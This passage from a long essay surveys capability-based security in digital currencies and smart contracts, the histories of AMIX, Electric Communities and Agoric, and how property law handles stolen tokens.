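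Tribble considers all-or-nothing transactions across separate systems difficult, and probably infeasible when some participants are malicious, so little is lost by using eventual sends there. Contracts on a single chain do lose something, because Ethereum already guarantees all-or-nothing transactions between them. Agoric accepted that loss when it built a chain whose contracts communicate by eventual sends.

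### Coins that nobody can copy

Engineers at Facebook took a different approach with Move, a language they introduced in 2019 for the company's planned digital currency. The blockchains Aptos and Sui now use versions of it. A Move programmer can declare a resource type, a kind of value that no program may copy or discard. In simplified form, a payment looks like this:

```
1  let payment = withdraw(&mut alice_balance, 10);
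2  deposit(&mut bob_balance, payment);
3  deposit(&mut carol_balance, payment);   // error: payment is gone
```

Line 2 transfers the coin, so line 3 has nothing left to deposit. The blockchain checks for such errors when somebody publishes a program, before anyone can run it. Only the module that defines a coin can create or destroy it. Miller's mint needs an issuer to make money exclusive, whereas the Move language makes the coin itself exclusive, so any contract can receive one as safely as a bank would.

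The guarantee of exclusivity holds only on the blockchain, because a computer elsewhere can copy any data it receives. Move's original design also restricted contracts to calling code that existed when they were compiled. This rules out most reentrancy but makes it harder to write a contract that works with programs written later. Exclusivity also doesn't prevent arithmetic errors. In May 2025, a faulty overflow check let a thief take more than $200 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. BlockSec (2026) lists smaller losses from two other Sui applications in April 2026, about $3.5 million from Volo through a compromised key and about $143,000 from Scallop through an accounting flaw.

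### Proving what a stranger's code can't do

Some researchers prefer to keep immediate calls and prove them safe. Yao and colleagues designed SCIF, a language that compiles to Solidity, the usual language for Ethereum contracts. Its compiler tracks which data and decisions an untrusted party could have influenced. Programmers must explicitly mark each place where a program lets untrusted input affect something trusted, so auditors know where to look. SCIF has no special support for overflow or rounding errors, and it can't control the order in which the network processes transactions.

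*Type-Confusion Security* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats confused deputies and reentrancy as one problem, in which an attacker supplies something that doesn't behave as its declared type promises. In the paper's example, each customer of an exchange provides a function that the exchange calls to collect payment. An attacker provides the exchange's own `pay` function, so the exchange pays out instead. The remedy is to label code as trusted or untrusted. The exchange marks the call as untrusted because the function came from a stranger, and `pay` refuses untrusted calls. To prevent reentrancy, a lock covers the whole trusted level until the first call returns. Such a lock could have stopped the GMX attack if the order book and vault had shared a label.

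They prove, with the proof assistant Lean, that for every program P and every attacker A, who may lie about types, there is an attacker A′ who obeys them, such that

behavior(P with run-time checks, A) = behavior(P without checks, A′).

A programmer therefore only has to consider attackers who follow the rules. The proof also covers the converse, so the checks can't be safe merely because they reject everything.

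Ren and colleagues describe this approach as less error-prone than capabilities, but they don't test that with programmers. Their model also assumes, as is true on Ethereum, that anyone can call any function and that each function receives the caller's identity. Under object-capability rules, the attacker would need a reference to `pay` before passing it to the exchange. Their approach seems to be a good defense for systems that can't restrict references.

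Drossopoulou and colleagues start from capabilities instead. They prove that a buyer without the key can't drain the shop's account, using the fact that while a stranger's code runs, it can reach only what was reachable from the stranger's object or from the arguments of the call. Calling back into the shop before returning, as Mallory did to the fund, therefore wouldn't help the buyer.

### What thieves took

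Reentrancy made contract failures famous, but it accounts for little of what BlockSec has recorded recently. Its roundups for the weeks beginning January 25, February 2, April 6, April 13 and April 20, 2026, list 28 incidents with losses of about $340 million. Sorted by cause, they rank as follows:

| Cause | Incidents | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys or compromised infrastructure | 4 | $295.1 million |
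| Accounting and arithmetic errors | 3 | $18.7 million |
| Calls to a target the attacker chose | 5 | $17.8 million |
| Other faulty checks on inputs or signatures | 8 | $4.0 million |
| Missing access control | 2 | $2.9 million |
| Token design, business logic and price data | 6 | $1.5 million |

The third row includes SwapNet and Aperture, which BlockSec classifies under input validation. None of the 28 incidents is listed as reentrancy. The sample is small, covering only five weeks, and a single theft of $290 million from KelpDAO dominates it. But the largest theft of 2025 was similar. Thieves subverted the way staff at the exchange Bybit approved transfers and took about $1.5 billion, far more than the $42 million taken from GMX.

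Capability design would most plausibly have prevented the calls to targets chosen by the attacker, which account for about 5% of the losses in the table. Including cases of missing access control raises the share to 6%. Without KelpDAO, these two figures become 36% and 41%. Capabilities can't correct arithmetic errors or bad prices. The figures are rough upper estimates because they assume that programmers would have used purses properly and made no new mistakes.

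Stolen keys are harder to classify, because capabilities might help in software that contract programmers don't control. In January 2026 the wallet company Holdstation lost about $100,000 after a developer installed a malicious extension for a code editor or browser. The extension took over a company wallet from the developer's machine, much as a Solitaire game could read its user's mail. Under least authority, the extension would have had no reference to the wallet.

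## What happened to the companies that tried to build it?

Three companies tried to turn parts of this design into a business. AMIX opened an online market for information in 1992, Electric Communities spent much of the 1990s on a virtual world, and Agoric built a blockchain after 2018. Chip Morningstar, who wrote the 2000 paper on mints with Miller and Bill Frantz, worked at all three. AMIX shared people and ideas with the capability designers, but its builders describe an ordinary central service whose customers had to trust the operator. The other two built on capabilities from the start.

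### AMIX

Phil Salin, an economist and student of Hayek, founded the American Information Exchange (AMIX) in 1984. Morningstar recalls in an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2019) that Salin worked out from economic principles what online services should look like and found that CompuServe and its rivals were nothing like that. Their customers bought information from the operator, but Salin wanted customers to buy it from each other. Autodesk, a maker of design software, began funding AMIX in June 1988, and Morningstar led the engineers.

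Whitaker (1992), in *AMIX Introduction*, forwarded AMIX's prospectus to several mailing lists and a few individuals, including Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. A seller dialed in from a PC, uploaded a report or a piece of software, and set a price between $1 and $500. Customers could also hire each other as consultants for up to $2,000, through structured email that led them from the first request through negotiation to delivery. They chose whether payment was due on agreement, delivery, acceptance or evaluation. AMIX moved the money between their accounts and, according to *From Habitat to Global Cyberspace* by Farmer, Morningstar and Crockford, mailed a monthly check to anyone with a positive balance.

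*What Agoric Learned from the American Information Exchange About Online Markets* (Morningstar, 2020) gives the example of a customer who hires a writer for $500, half in advance and half on delivery by the end of the month. The agreement triggers the first $250 payment. When the article arrives, the system checks the date and pays the rest. It can't judge whether the article is what the customer wanted, so the contract also has to cover what happens if it isn't. The contract might allow a partial payment or a fixed number of revisions, or send the dispute to a neutral third party. The American Information Exchange (AMIX) kept a record of the negotiation, the terms and the work, and could pass all of it to an arbitrator in a standard form. An agreement that combines automated terms with natural-language terms left to an arbiter is called a split contract. Morningstar thinks AMIX may have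 been the first smart-contract system in production, and says it influenced Szabo.

Information is awkward to sell because a buyer who reads a report to check that it is worth the price no longer needs to buy it. AMIX instead gave buyers evidence about the seller, such as earlier buyers' reviews and how often the seller's deals had ended in disputes.

The company charged sellers 40% of the first $50 of each payment, 25% of the next $50, 15% of the next $400, and 10% of anything above that.

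| Price | Fee | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.00 | 40% |
| $100 | $32.50 | 32.5% |
| $500 | $92.50 | 18.5% |
| $2,000 | $242.50 | 12.1% |

The writer in Morningstar's example would have paid more than the table shows, because AMIX treated each installment as a separate transaction. The fee on each of two $250 payments would have been $55, or 22%. Customers also paid $50 to join, $3 an hour to connect, and $1 for every 100 kilobytes they transferred, which took six or seven minutes on the required modem. AMIX took its largest share from small sales, even though the prospectus promised that analysts could profitably sell smaller and cheaper reports than before.

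John Walker, a founder of Autodesk, had to defend AMIX long before it had any customers. In *Understanding AMIX* (1989), a memo to other executives, he wrote that it could fail because of its technology, its marketing, or its timing. He did not think the engineering delays mattered much, since finishing the software would only give AMIX a chance to succeed. He also argued that nobody could measure demand in advance. The market for fast copies on plain paper was effectively zero the year before anyone knew they were possible, and Xerox then built a huge business on them. This is a fair point about forecasts, but it isn't evidence that AMIX would succeed, because products that nobody ever wants also start with no market.

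Walker hoped Autodesk would wait to see how AMIX did in the market. But on August 20, 1992, under a new chief executive, Carol Bartz, Autodesk announced that it was giving up AMIX because the company did not fit its core business. The press releases in Autodesk's *Farewell, Xanadu* (1992) show that AMIX had only recently opened to the public, with binding arbitration for disputes. In 1993 Walker negotiated to fund a relaunch on the Internet but, according to a footnote on Fourmilab, Walker's website, broke off the talks over a tax dispute with California. Morningstar preferred not to discuss on the record what else had happened at Autodesk. AMIX's public market ran too briefly to show much about demand, and the praise in its prospectus came from industry figures before trading began.

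AMIX may have had its most lasting effect through the Palo Alto office it shared for about five years with Xanadu, a hypertext project that Autodesk also funded. Miller and Dean Tribble worked there, and in a 2004 post on Habitat Chronicles, Morningstar credits them with introducing AMIX's engineers to capabilities.

### Electric Communities

Before AMIX, Morningstar and Randy Farmer worked on Habitat, which Lucasfilm began building in 1985 for the Commodore 64, a cheap home computer. *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat* (Morningstar and Farmer, 1990) calls it one of the first attempts at a very large commercial virtual world. Players appeared as cartoon figures called avatars and paid for things in tokens. The economy suffered from inflation because the system gave out tokens faster than its vending machines took them in. The machines could supply endless copies of everything they sold,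 so players soon had all the ordinary goods they wanted. They then bid up the price of rare prize heads for their avatars to hundreds of times that of common ones.

The Japanese version also had a currency bug. A teleport booth charged two tokens. If a player had only one, the booth gave −1 token in change, which the host computer stored as 65,535 tokens. The mint's `Nat` check is designed to reject negative results like this. After a week of debate, the players voluntarily returned more than 250,000 tokens, and the operators shared them out equally.

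Habitat's makers were more troubled that everything depended on one central server and that players couldn't add new kinds of objects. Text-based worlds called MUDs did let players write programs, but Electric Communities' *Commerce and Society in Cyberspace* (1995) says that anyone who could program a MUD had "essentially godlike powers" over it, so nothing in it could be private or secure.

Morningstar, Farmer and Douglas Crockford formed Electric Communities in 1993 as a consulting partnership. Fujitsu paid them to spend half their time bringing Habitat back to the United States and the other half designing a successor. Venture capitalists later funded the successor, first called Microcosm and then EC Habitats. In *The socialization of cyberspace*, Crockford and Farmer (1996) argued that only a decentralized system could grow large enough to sustain such a virtual world.

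Morningstar's *The Unum Pattern* (2019) explains the arrangement with a teacup on a table in a room. One user's computer might hold the authoritative version of the teacup, another's the table, and a third's the room, while each also displayed the other two objects. If a visitor brought in a new kind of object, its program had to run on other users' computers. Morningstar's *Making Java A Secure Programming Language* (1997) described the requirement as letting mutually suspicious objects of uncertain origin share one address space, meaning the same region of a computer's memory. Java came close to meeting this requirement but did not fully meet it.

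Rival companies were meanwhile promoting a standard for virtual worlds called Living Worlds. In *Living Worlds Considered Harmful*, Crockford (1997) objected that the standard's documentation mentioned security only to point out a hole in another standard. The documentation did give the example of an imported puppy that isn't housetrained, but it offered no way to control the damage. Crockford rejected signed code as an answer because a signature can show who wrote the puppy's program but doesn't limit what the program can do in someone else's virtual living room.

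The company also wanted strangers to be able to trade. Its 1995 white paper contrasts the Internet with the department store Macy's. A customer can return defective pants to Macy's because the store will be in the same place next week, has a manager who handles complaints, and must obey a court. A customer who had only a seller's network address had none of these protections, so the design included modules for money, credentials, contracts and settling disputes.

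The programming language for all this was E, an extension of Java that added messages between machines, a way to hide network delays, and capability security. Electric Communities' *The E Programmer's Manual* (1996) says E's fundamental idea was to apply the core of Tribble's language Joule to Java. The Reno Project's *EC Habitats*, a history kept by enthusiasts, dates E's release to March 1996.

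EC Habitats was mostly written in E. Crockford (2001), in *Communities.com Intellectual Property*, reports that the alpha test ran well and gave a pleasing experience, but only on very high-end computers. The company had already replaced one of its patented inventions, for managing trust, because it was too slow. The company shelved the project in May 1998.

Electric Communities struggled with hard research problems as well as slow computers. Marc Stiegler, later Miller's co-author on the vending machine, managed the schedule there with color-coded charts and had to add a new color, purple, for tasks that required somebody's PhD thesis. Morningstar told the Computer History Museum that the chart was full of purple boxes.

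One purple box was persistence, which the mint relies on to survive a crash between two updates. In a 2006 post on Habitat Chronicles, Morningstar describes a system that automatically saved the entire state of every object, so that programmers wouldn't have to think about it. It worked but saved far more than anyone needed, and whenever programmers changed an object's code, they had to make years of saved state fit the new version. The company had lost "literally years of development resources" by the time it gave up and made programmers choose what to save.

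Another problem, which the company called containership, was more directly about ownership. Suppose a user puts the teacup in a box, and a different machine controls each object. If the teacup's machine sets the teacup's location, it can move the teacup into places where it doesn't belong. If the box's machine sets it, that machine can list anything as the box's contents. The two machines need some kind of handshake, and in 2019 Morningstar still thought that designing one could be a PhD project. The mint avoids this problem by keeping both purses at one issuer. A world spread over its users' machines has no such common authority unless its designers add one.

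The company bought two other chat businesses, renamed itself Communities.com, and grew to about 195 employees. It filed for liquidation on March 5, 2001. Morningstar thinks a small team with two more years might have finished the original system, but admits it might equally have spent the time having fun with technology. The company had released an open-source scripting language that was lighter but had E's security properties, and the group behind the ERights website continued to develop it. Morningstar and Crockford had more success with JSON, a format for sending data that they named at their next company. JSON carries text and numbers but no references, so unlike E's protocol it can't pass a capability.

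### Agoric

Miller, Tribble and others founded Agoric in 2018, taking the name from the 1988 papers. Of the three companies, it came closest to putting the whole model into use with real money. Its JavaScript contracts communicate by eventual sends and trade through Zoe. The chain had a staking token, BLD, and a stablecoin, IST, issued by a system called Inter Protocol. IST was meant to stay worth one dollar, and users also paid transaction fees with it.

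Agoric's business plan centered on JavaScript. Millions of programmers already knew the language, and Agoric hoped they would write contracts in it rather than have to learn one of Ethereum's languages. In a 2025 open letter to Agoric's community, Tribble, the chief executive, acknowledged that this hope had "proved overly optimistic" in the market of 2022. A later product, Orchestration, let one contract control assets on several chains. It attracted interest, but it also depended on outside developers building something users wanted, and Tribble called that route too long and indirect. By then the company had cut staff, and the price of BLD had fallen noticeably.

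Agoric then decided to build an application itself. In its announcement, Agoric (2025) wrote that "complexity is the enemy of adoption" and promised a single product that would move users' cryptocurrency between chains in search of better returns. Users would pay fees in BLD instead of IST. By July, members of the Agoric forum were debating a proposal to wind down Inter Protocol. In October they were considering proposals to liquidate its reserve and to deploy a beta version of the new product, Ymax.

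The chain was still running in 2026, and its developers announced the 23rd upgrade on May 26. Holders of BLD spent much of that spring discussing how to make the token scarcer, for instance by capping the supply or destroying a token each time somebody collected a staking reward. Tribble had written in 2025 that the company had enough money for more than two years.

### The parts that lasted

Some of the technology has done better inside other companies' products. Hardened JavaScript, the current name for the Secure EcmaScript of the 2013 paper, helps protect MetaMask, a widely used cryptocurrency wallet. Like most JavaScript applications, MetaMask includes hundreds of packages by outside programmers, any of which could contain malicious code after its next update. A tool called LavaMoat runs each package in its own compartment and starts it with only the references, and therefore the powers,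 that MetaMask's developers have put on an access list. As a result, a package that formats dates cannot reach the network or the wallet's keys.

Cloudflare sells a hosting service, Workers, that runs customers' programs in its data centers. Capabilities come with the hosting, and customers don't have to learn the theory to use them. A program receives its database or file store as an object it can call, so it has no password to leak. Since 2024, programs have also been able to send each other functions and objects to call remotely. The recipient can send requests that depend on the result of an earlier call before that result arrives, a technique derived from E's network protocol.

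These uses have also shown how much security depends on the implementation. In 2019 Figma, a design tool, ran other people's plug-ins in an earlier sandbox that Agoric had helped develop. Researchers found ways to escape it that year. Figma moved the plug-ins to a separate JavaScript engine, which shares no objects with the surrounding page.

In 2023 the maintainers of Hardened JavaScript disclosed a security hole in their software. They had to block `import(...)`, an expression that loads new code and, unlike an ordinary function, can't be removed from the language. Their software therefore searched each program's text for the expression before running the program. The search ignored `import` when a dot came before it, because `thing.import()` is a harmless method call. But JavaScript also has an operator written as three dots, so an attacker could write `{...import(x)}` without being detected.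 On Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside browsers, a program that started with no references could use this to run arbitrary code.

The fix was a small change to the search pattern. But Miller's argument about how references spread assumes that the language offers no other way to obtain them. JavaScript was not designed for this and gains new features almost every year, so people have to keep finding and closing other routes, and missing one in a wallet could cost users their money.

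### Why didn't the companies succeed?

Bad timing explains much of AMIX's failure. It lost its backer just before the web took off, and Morningstar says eBay later filled much of the niche AMIX had aimed at. EBay's success suggests that people did want to trade with strangers online, but that they didn't need capabilities to do so, since a central operator with accounts and reputations was enough. Timing explains less of Agoric's trouble, because it entered a business where Ethereum had already attracted developers and money.

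Electric Communities suffered from missing infrastructure, much of which it chose to build itself. It needed a language, a network protocol, persistence and a 3D world before it could find out whether anyone wanted to use that world. Tribble's letter describes a similar pattern at Agoric, which set out to build a platform for "an entire new economy" and completed many important pieces before turning to a product of its own.

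All three companies also faced the problem that a market is of little use to its first participants. AMIX tried to solve it by admitting sellers months before buyers and waiving their monthly fees for 1992. Agoric had to persuade developers to leave chains where they could combine their contracts with hundreds of others in a single transaction. Its own design gave up that ability for safety. This trade-off probably made recruitment harder, though the letter doesn't mention it.

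Morningstar explains that nobody buys a solution before they believe they have the problem. Electric Communities once tried to give Sun's Java division a better way to reclaim unused memory across a network, and the division wasn't interested. That example isn't about security, but Crockford's complaint about Living Worlds is. The project had signed up IBM and Apple as supporters while barely addressing security. MetaMask and Cloudflare adopted capability techniques when attacks on their own products could drive customers away. Demand for this kind of security seems to come much more from companies that would bear the losses than from individual users choosing where to trade.

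None of these accounts attributes a company's failure to a forged reference or a faulty purse, so they give little reason to think the basic mechanism is unsound. They also don't show that the larger economic idea works, because Miller and Drexler expected the benefits to come from large numbers of programs with different owners trading with one another, and none of the three companies ever had such a population.

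In the years after 2005, Morningstar built a platform at Yahoo for virtual currencies in games, designed so that money could not appear or vanish by mistake. Yahoo never deployed it because its lawyers couldn't work out how to record the sale of virtual money as revenue under American accounting rules. The company left the market to competitors such as Zynga.

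## What can legal property do that a capability cannot?

Suppose Alice keeps ten tokens, worth $100 each, in a purse at an issuer on another machine. Her reference to the purse contains a long secret number, and anyone who copies the number has the reference. Mallory gets a malicious browser extension onto Alice's laptop and copies the number. Mallory's program deposits Alice's ten tokens into Mallory's own purse. The issuer finds Alice's purse in its table, confirms that it holds ten tokens, and moves them. Mallory sells the tokens to Bob for $1,200. Bob checks the issuer, pays through an escrow agent, and has no idea that anything is wrong.

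All the issuer's software worked as intended. The rule that nobody can affect the balance of a purse they don't have still holds, because Mallory had the purse. The issuer can't distinguish Mallory's request from one made by Alice, and the mint has no method for complaints. Bob has the only reference to the purse that now holds the tokens, so he can spend them and Alice can't.

### Title and possession

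A lawyer would ask both who has the stolen tokens and who is entitled to them. If Mallory had stolen Alice's bicycle, Mallory would have possession but Alice would keep title, the legal right of ownership. Mallory couldn't sell Bob a right that Mallory didn't have. Lawyers call this *nemo dat*, Latin for "nobody gives". Alice could recover the bicycle from Bob, and he would have to pursue Mallory for his money.

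Courts make exceptions, especially for cash. A shopkeeper who accepts a stolen $20 bill in good faith may keep it, because having to investigate the history of every bill would greatly slow trade. Under either rule, an innocent person loses something but has a claim against Mallory. Alice could seek damages for the $1,000 she lost, or restitution, which would take away Mallory's $1,200 gain.

American law now treats many digital tokens more like cash than like bicycles. The change came in Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that takes effect in each state that enacts it. Here is who would be entitled to Alice's property in different situations:

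| Who has it now | The mint's code | Bicycle | Token under Article 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallory | Mallory | Alice | Alice |
| Bob, who bought it honestly | Bob | Alice | Bob |
| Bob, who bought it knowing of the theft | Bob | Alice | Alice |
| Bob, who received it as a gift | Bob | Alice | Alice |
| Carol, who knew of the theft but bought it from an honest Bob | Carol | Alice | Carol |

The code produces the same result as Article 12 for the honest buyer, but only because it leaves the tokens with whoever has them. It can't check what Bob knew or whether he paid. Carol wins because a buyer acquires whatever rights the seller had. Without that rule, news of the theft could leave Bob with tokens that nobody would buy.

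### What counts as control

Delaware's version of Article 12, *Controllable Electronic Records*, protects a buyer who obtains control of a token, gives value for it, acts in good faith, and has no notice of another person's property claim. To have control, a person must be able to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the token, keep others from doing so, and transfer it. They must also be able to show that they have these powers, and a cryptographic key is enough to show this.

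A bare reference usually fails this test, because its holder can't exclude the other holders. A purse comes much closer to passing, because its holder can move the tokens to a purse that nobody else can reach. Two people can share these powers and both have control, unless one needs the other's cooperation while the other can act alone. A holder also keeps control when a program, such as an option contract, will transfer the token later. It is harder to decide whether a holder has control if the issuer could rewrite any balance, although the statute presumes that a person with the listed powers has them exclusively.

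Article 12 also suits systems like Tallon, where the mint cancels old coins and issues new ones. Under the article, Alice can't defeat Bob's protection by arguing that the coins he bought were different from hers. Article 12 excludes bank deposits and investment property such as shares, which come under other rules.

For some tokens, Article 12 supplies the link to cash that the mint's code lacks. An issuer can promise to pay whoever controls a particular record, and an honest buyer of the record then gets the right to payment free of other people's claims. In its explanation of Article 12, the Maine Legislature calls this an attribute of negotiability, the quality that lets people pass checks from hand to hand. For most other rights, the protection covers only the token, so Bob may own a token that represents a painting and still lose the painting.

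UNIDROIT (2023), an intergovernmental organization that works to harmonize private law, adopted similar principles for any country to use. The principles define control in nearly the same way, keep *nemo dat* as the general rule, and make an exception for an innocent buyer who obtains control. They leave other questions to each country's law, including whether a token gives its owner rights in another asset.

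Britain has gone less far. English law traditionally recognized two kinds of personal property: things in possession, such as cars, and things in action, such as shares or debts. The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, in force since December 2, 2025, has one operative section, which provides that something can be property even if it fits neither category. The Law Commission, whose draft bill Parliament closely followed, explains in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* that recent court decisions were already moving this way but some uncertainty remained. The Act does not define control or choose between Alice and Bob, and the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that it leaves judges free to develop suitable rules.

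### Undoing a transfer

Alice might also have sent the tokens herself because someone lied to her, threatened her, or gave her the wrong account number. The mint would accept each of these transfers as a valid deposit. A court can treat the transfer as defective and order the recipient to return the tokens or pay their value.

An issuer could build this in with very little code. Any program with references to two purses can already move money between them, so the issuer only has to keep a reference to every purse and give an official access to the collection:

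```
1  const purses = new Map();        // account name -> purse
2  const bailiff = def({
3    move: (amount, from, to) =>
4      purses.get(to).deposit(amount, purses.get(from))
5  });
```

The issuer would have to register every purse that customers create, or Mallory could put the tokens in an unlisted one. It would also need customers' names, which the original mint did not. Customers would have to trust the bailiff's judgment and security, since anyone who stole the bailiff's reference could empty every purse. The bailiff would be powerless once Mallory had exchanged the tokens for something at another issuer.

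*Contracts Ex Machina* (Werbach and Cornell, 2017), a law review article on smart contracts, describes a safer arrangement for sales. The buyer, the seller and an arbitrator each have a key, and any two of them can release the payment. The arbitrator can settle a dispute but can't take the money alone. But the parties have to set this up before the sale, and a thief has no reason to agree to it.

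### Death and debt

If Alice dies without telling anyone her secret number, nobody inherits the purse. The tokens may sit there forever, although the law would recognize her heirs even if she had made no plans. Werbach and Cornell describe a programmed will that her executor activates with a private key. It pays everything to her spouse. If the executor uses a second key to confirm that the spouse has died too, it instead divides everything equally between two children. Alice has to trust the executor not to use the first key while she is alive. She could do without an executor by having the program pay her heirs if she fails to check in for a year, but then she would lose her tokens if she were in a coma for that long.

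Debts are a different problem because claims can exceed assets. Say Alice has $1,000 in tokens and owes $1,200: $800 to a lender with a security interest in the tokens, $300 to a supplier, and $100 to a neighbor whose fence she damaged. If a program pays each creditor on request, the last to ask will get only part of what they are owed, or nothing. In a typical bankruptcy, ignoring costs, the lender would get $800 and the others would share the remaining $200 in proportion to their claims, so the supplier would get $150 and the neighbor $50.

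A contract could hold Alice's tokens and pay her creditors in this order, but only if it had a complete list of them. The list might omit the neighbor, who never made a contract with her. Alice could also hide assets in purses at other issuers. A bankruptcy trustee can demand information from her and sometimes recover payments she made to favored creditors shortly before the bankruptcy. To do the same in software, a trustee would need authority over Alice's purses at every issuer and the power to withdraw money from the people she had paid.

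Until recently, even the law left lenders unsure how their claims on digital assets ranked. The Transactional Lawyer (2022) explains that someone who lent money against Bitcoin might rank behind a lender to an earlier owner. To search for earlier claims, the new lender needed the names of previous owners, which the blockchain doesn't record. This problem was a principal reason for drafting the 2022 amendments that included Article 12.

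If an issuer goes bankrupt, Alice's reference doesn't settle whether the cash behind her balance belongs to her or is available to the issuer's other creditors. The law has to settle that, which is why UNIDROIT's principles cover the insolvency of custodians.

### Strangers and standards

Mallory never agreed to the issuer's rules but still had a legal duty to leave Alice's tokens alone. Contracts mostly bind the people who make them, whereas property rights also bind strangers. In the abstract of *Property Law* (2024), Rose calls property a social institution that depends on people respecting each other's claims. Mallory didn't, but other strangers usually do. Someone who finds Alice's laptop on a train has a duty not to empty her purse, even if the secret number is on the screen.

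An issuer can't impose that duty, though it can refuse to serve people who violate it. It could mark stolen tokens and reject deposits of them, but it would have to replace simple balances with a history for each token, and buyers would have to check those histories. Tokens would no longer be interchangeable, and everybody would depend on whoever decided which ones were stolen.

That decision would often depend on terms that are hard to program. Under Article 12, for example, Bob's case depends on his good faith. If he had paid $200 for tokens worth $1,000, a judge might wonder why he wasn't suspicious, and would want to hear about the market that day and what Mallory had told Bob.

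Programs apply precise rules better than standards such as "reasonable", which leave part of the decision until the facts are known. In Werbach and Cornell's example, crop insurance pays a farmer if the temperature stays above 100 degrees for more than five days in a row. A program can check a weather website and count the days. But if the weather service moved its thermometer from a field to an asphalt parking lot, the program would keep counting, while a judge could ask whether the parties meant the temperature of the crops. The issuer could refer such questions to an arbiter, as AMIX did, but its customers would then have to trust the arbiter as well as the code.

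### Rights too small for a court

Software can enforce limits on rights that would be too expensive to enforce in court. If calling the `reader` that Alice gave Bob also set `enabled` to false, he could read the file only once. She could also make a version that stops working at 5 p.m. or after one cent's worth of use. A lawsuit over one cent would cost thousands of dollars in legal fees, if a court agreed to hear it at all.

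Smith (2009), in *Modularity in Property, Intellectual Property, and Organizations*, gives a simple model of the expense. A fence defines rough rights cheaply, but its cost rises steeply if people try to use it to regulate noise or smells. Rules about particular uses are expensive at first and are better only when the parties need precision. A wrapper makes even the first detailed rule cheap, at least where a program handles every use. This is a big advantage, which Smith's theory helps explain.

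The law also limits the kinds of property that people can create because, as Rose notes, strangers need to understand the rules. A wrapper can have terms that nobody else has used. Someone who acquires it is bound by those terms even without reading them, since a forbidden request fails. But a buyer still has to understand the terms, and so do people who inherit the system from its programmer.

Prevention also works when compensation would be useless because the thief is anonymous, penniless or abroad. The trading-app customers whose SwapNet approvals lasted for only one trade were not at risk in the January 2026 theft. Raskin (2017), in *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, calls such automation preemptive self-help and argues that legislatures and courts should not discourage it. He distinguishes strong smart contracts, which are hard to revoke or modify, from weak ones. By that definition,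 Bob's access to the file is weak because Alice can switch it off, while the payment in his purse is strong.

Instant revocation can hurt the person who loses access. If Bob paid for a month of access and Alice disabled `reader` after a day, the code would enforce her decision immediately. To get his money back, Bob would have to rely on a refund clause in the program or go to court. Prevention also has the drawback of taking effect before anyone has heard both sides.

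### Are smart contracts contracts?

Werbach and Cornell think a smart contract is a contract, although they find the fit awkward. Someone who sets up a program that pays automatically is like someone who balances a pail of water on a door, who isn't promising to soak the next person through but has arranged for it to happen. But some contracts leave no promise to perform. In a conveyance, for example, the owner transfers property on the spot. They conclude that a smart contract qualifies because the parties use it voluntarily to change their rights and duties, even if they never expect to go to court. They would still use the courts if they needed to.

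Gerhardt and Thaw disagree in *Bot Contracts*. They compare a smart contract to two friends agreeing to press the button that unlocks a car. Once they press it, the doors unlock, and no later decision can change that. In their view, an agreement is a contract only if a court can provide a remedy, and no court can reverse a completed blockchain transaction, even one induced by fraud.

This confuses reversing an event with remedying it. A judge can't undo the breaking of a window but can order whoever broke it to pay. If Alice can identify the person who defrauded her, a judge can order that person to send her new tokens or dollars. Gerhardt and Thaw make a stronger case about defendants who can't be found and about the practical benefit of avoiding slow, unpredictable litigation.

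Werbach and Cornell also argue that smart contracts could never replace contract law, even in theory, because they believe contract law exists mainly to deal with complaints after a deal goes wrong. When Abby promises to repay a loan, the promise already gives her a reason to pay, and the law lets the lender sue if she doesn't. A program that always performs might do better than the law if the law's purpose were to make people keep their promises or to let them bind themselves reliably. Their view of contract law seems too narrow, because lenders also count on being able to sue when they decide whether to lend. Their conclusion still holds, since the parties to a contract will always fail to foresee something.

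Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, adds that smart contracts rest on a narrow view of what law does, because they leave out the complex ways people use contracts. Two companies that have worked together for years may let a late delivery pass, even though their contract includes a penalty. A program would collect the penalty unless somebody had coded an exception.

Cohney and Hoffman are more confident about the courts. They complain that other scholars, including Werbach and Cornell, concentrate on code that works as intended. Their example is Lockdrop, the contract that a stranger could have frozen with a tiny payment. The project behind it, Edgeware, had no ordinary written contract with investors, but its white paper promised "downside protection" against attacks and described the mechanism as failsafe. The code was public, so a skilled investor could in theory have found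 the flaw. If the freeze had happened, a judge would have had to decide how much weight to give the white paper and the code. Cohney and Hoffman argue that contract law can make sense of such cases. That was partly a prediction, because in 2020 they knew of no body of decisions directly addressing failed contract code.

Courts can intervene more easily in the capability designs than in public blockchains. Werbach and Cornell point out that on a blockchain, someone who wants to stop a contract may have nobody to sue. Alice's issuer and contract host are identifiable parties, perhaps companies, so a court can order them to freeze a purse or restore a balance. Blockchains were meant to eliminate the need to trust such middlemen, but having them can help the victim of a theft.

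### Property, possession or a key?

A bare reference is most like a key. It opens one thing, its holder can copy it, and it works for anyone who steals it. The shape of some physical keys limits which doors they open, and a wrapper limits access far more precisely.

A purse that only Alice can reach gives her something closer to possession. Article 12 and the UNIDROIT principles call this control and attach legal consequences to it without treating it as ownership. Her control comes from the issuer's bookkeeping, so it lasts only as long as the issuer follows its rules.

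Neither the key nor the purse is property in the full sense. *Property and Information* (Schroeder and Carlson, 2025) draws on the philosopher Hegel, who held that a claim to something becomes rightful only when others freely recognize it, so taking it first is not enough. A capability works the same whether or not others recognize the holder's claim. Mallory could use it without anyone's approval, and it was no help to Alice once the tokens were gone. Alice still has a valid legal claim against Mallory, which she can pursue without knowing any purse's secret number.

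## How can a digital right bind anything in the physical world?

Alice's claim against Mallory is worth something because a court can send people to collect the money, which a program can't do. Miller and Stiegler faced this problem in 2003, when they proposed smart contracts as a way for poor people to borrow against their homes. They began with an estimate by the economist Hernando de Soto that people in the Third World held $9.3 trillion worth of buildings without formal title. A family may be secure in such a house because no neighbor would try to evict them. But a distant bank won't accept the house as collateral unless it is confident it could evict the family.

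Miller and Stiegler suggested that a well-known foreign company could keep the record of a house's title while a contract host ran the mortgage as a program. If the borrower stopped paying, the program would transfer the title to the bank. They conceded that the program could not make anyone leave the house. In their example, a stranger phones Bob and tells him to move out because his late father took a loan from a bank that Bob has never heard of. Bob has no reason to believe the caller. His neighbors could evict him if they agreed he should go, but they have no reason to take the bank's side.

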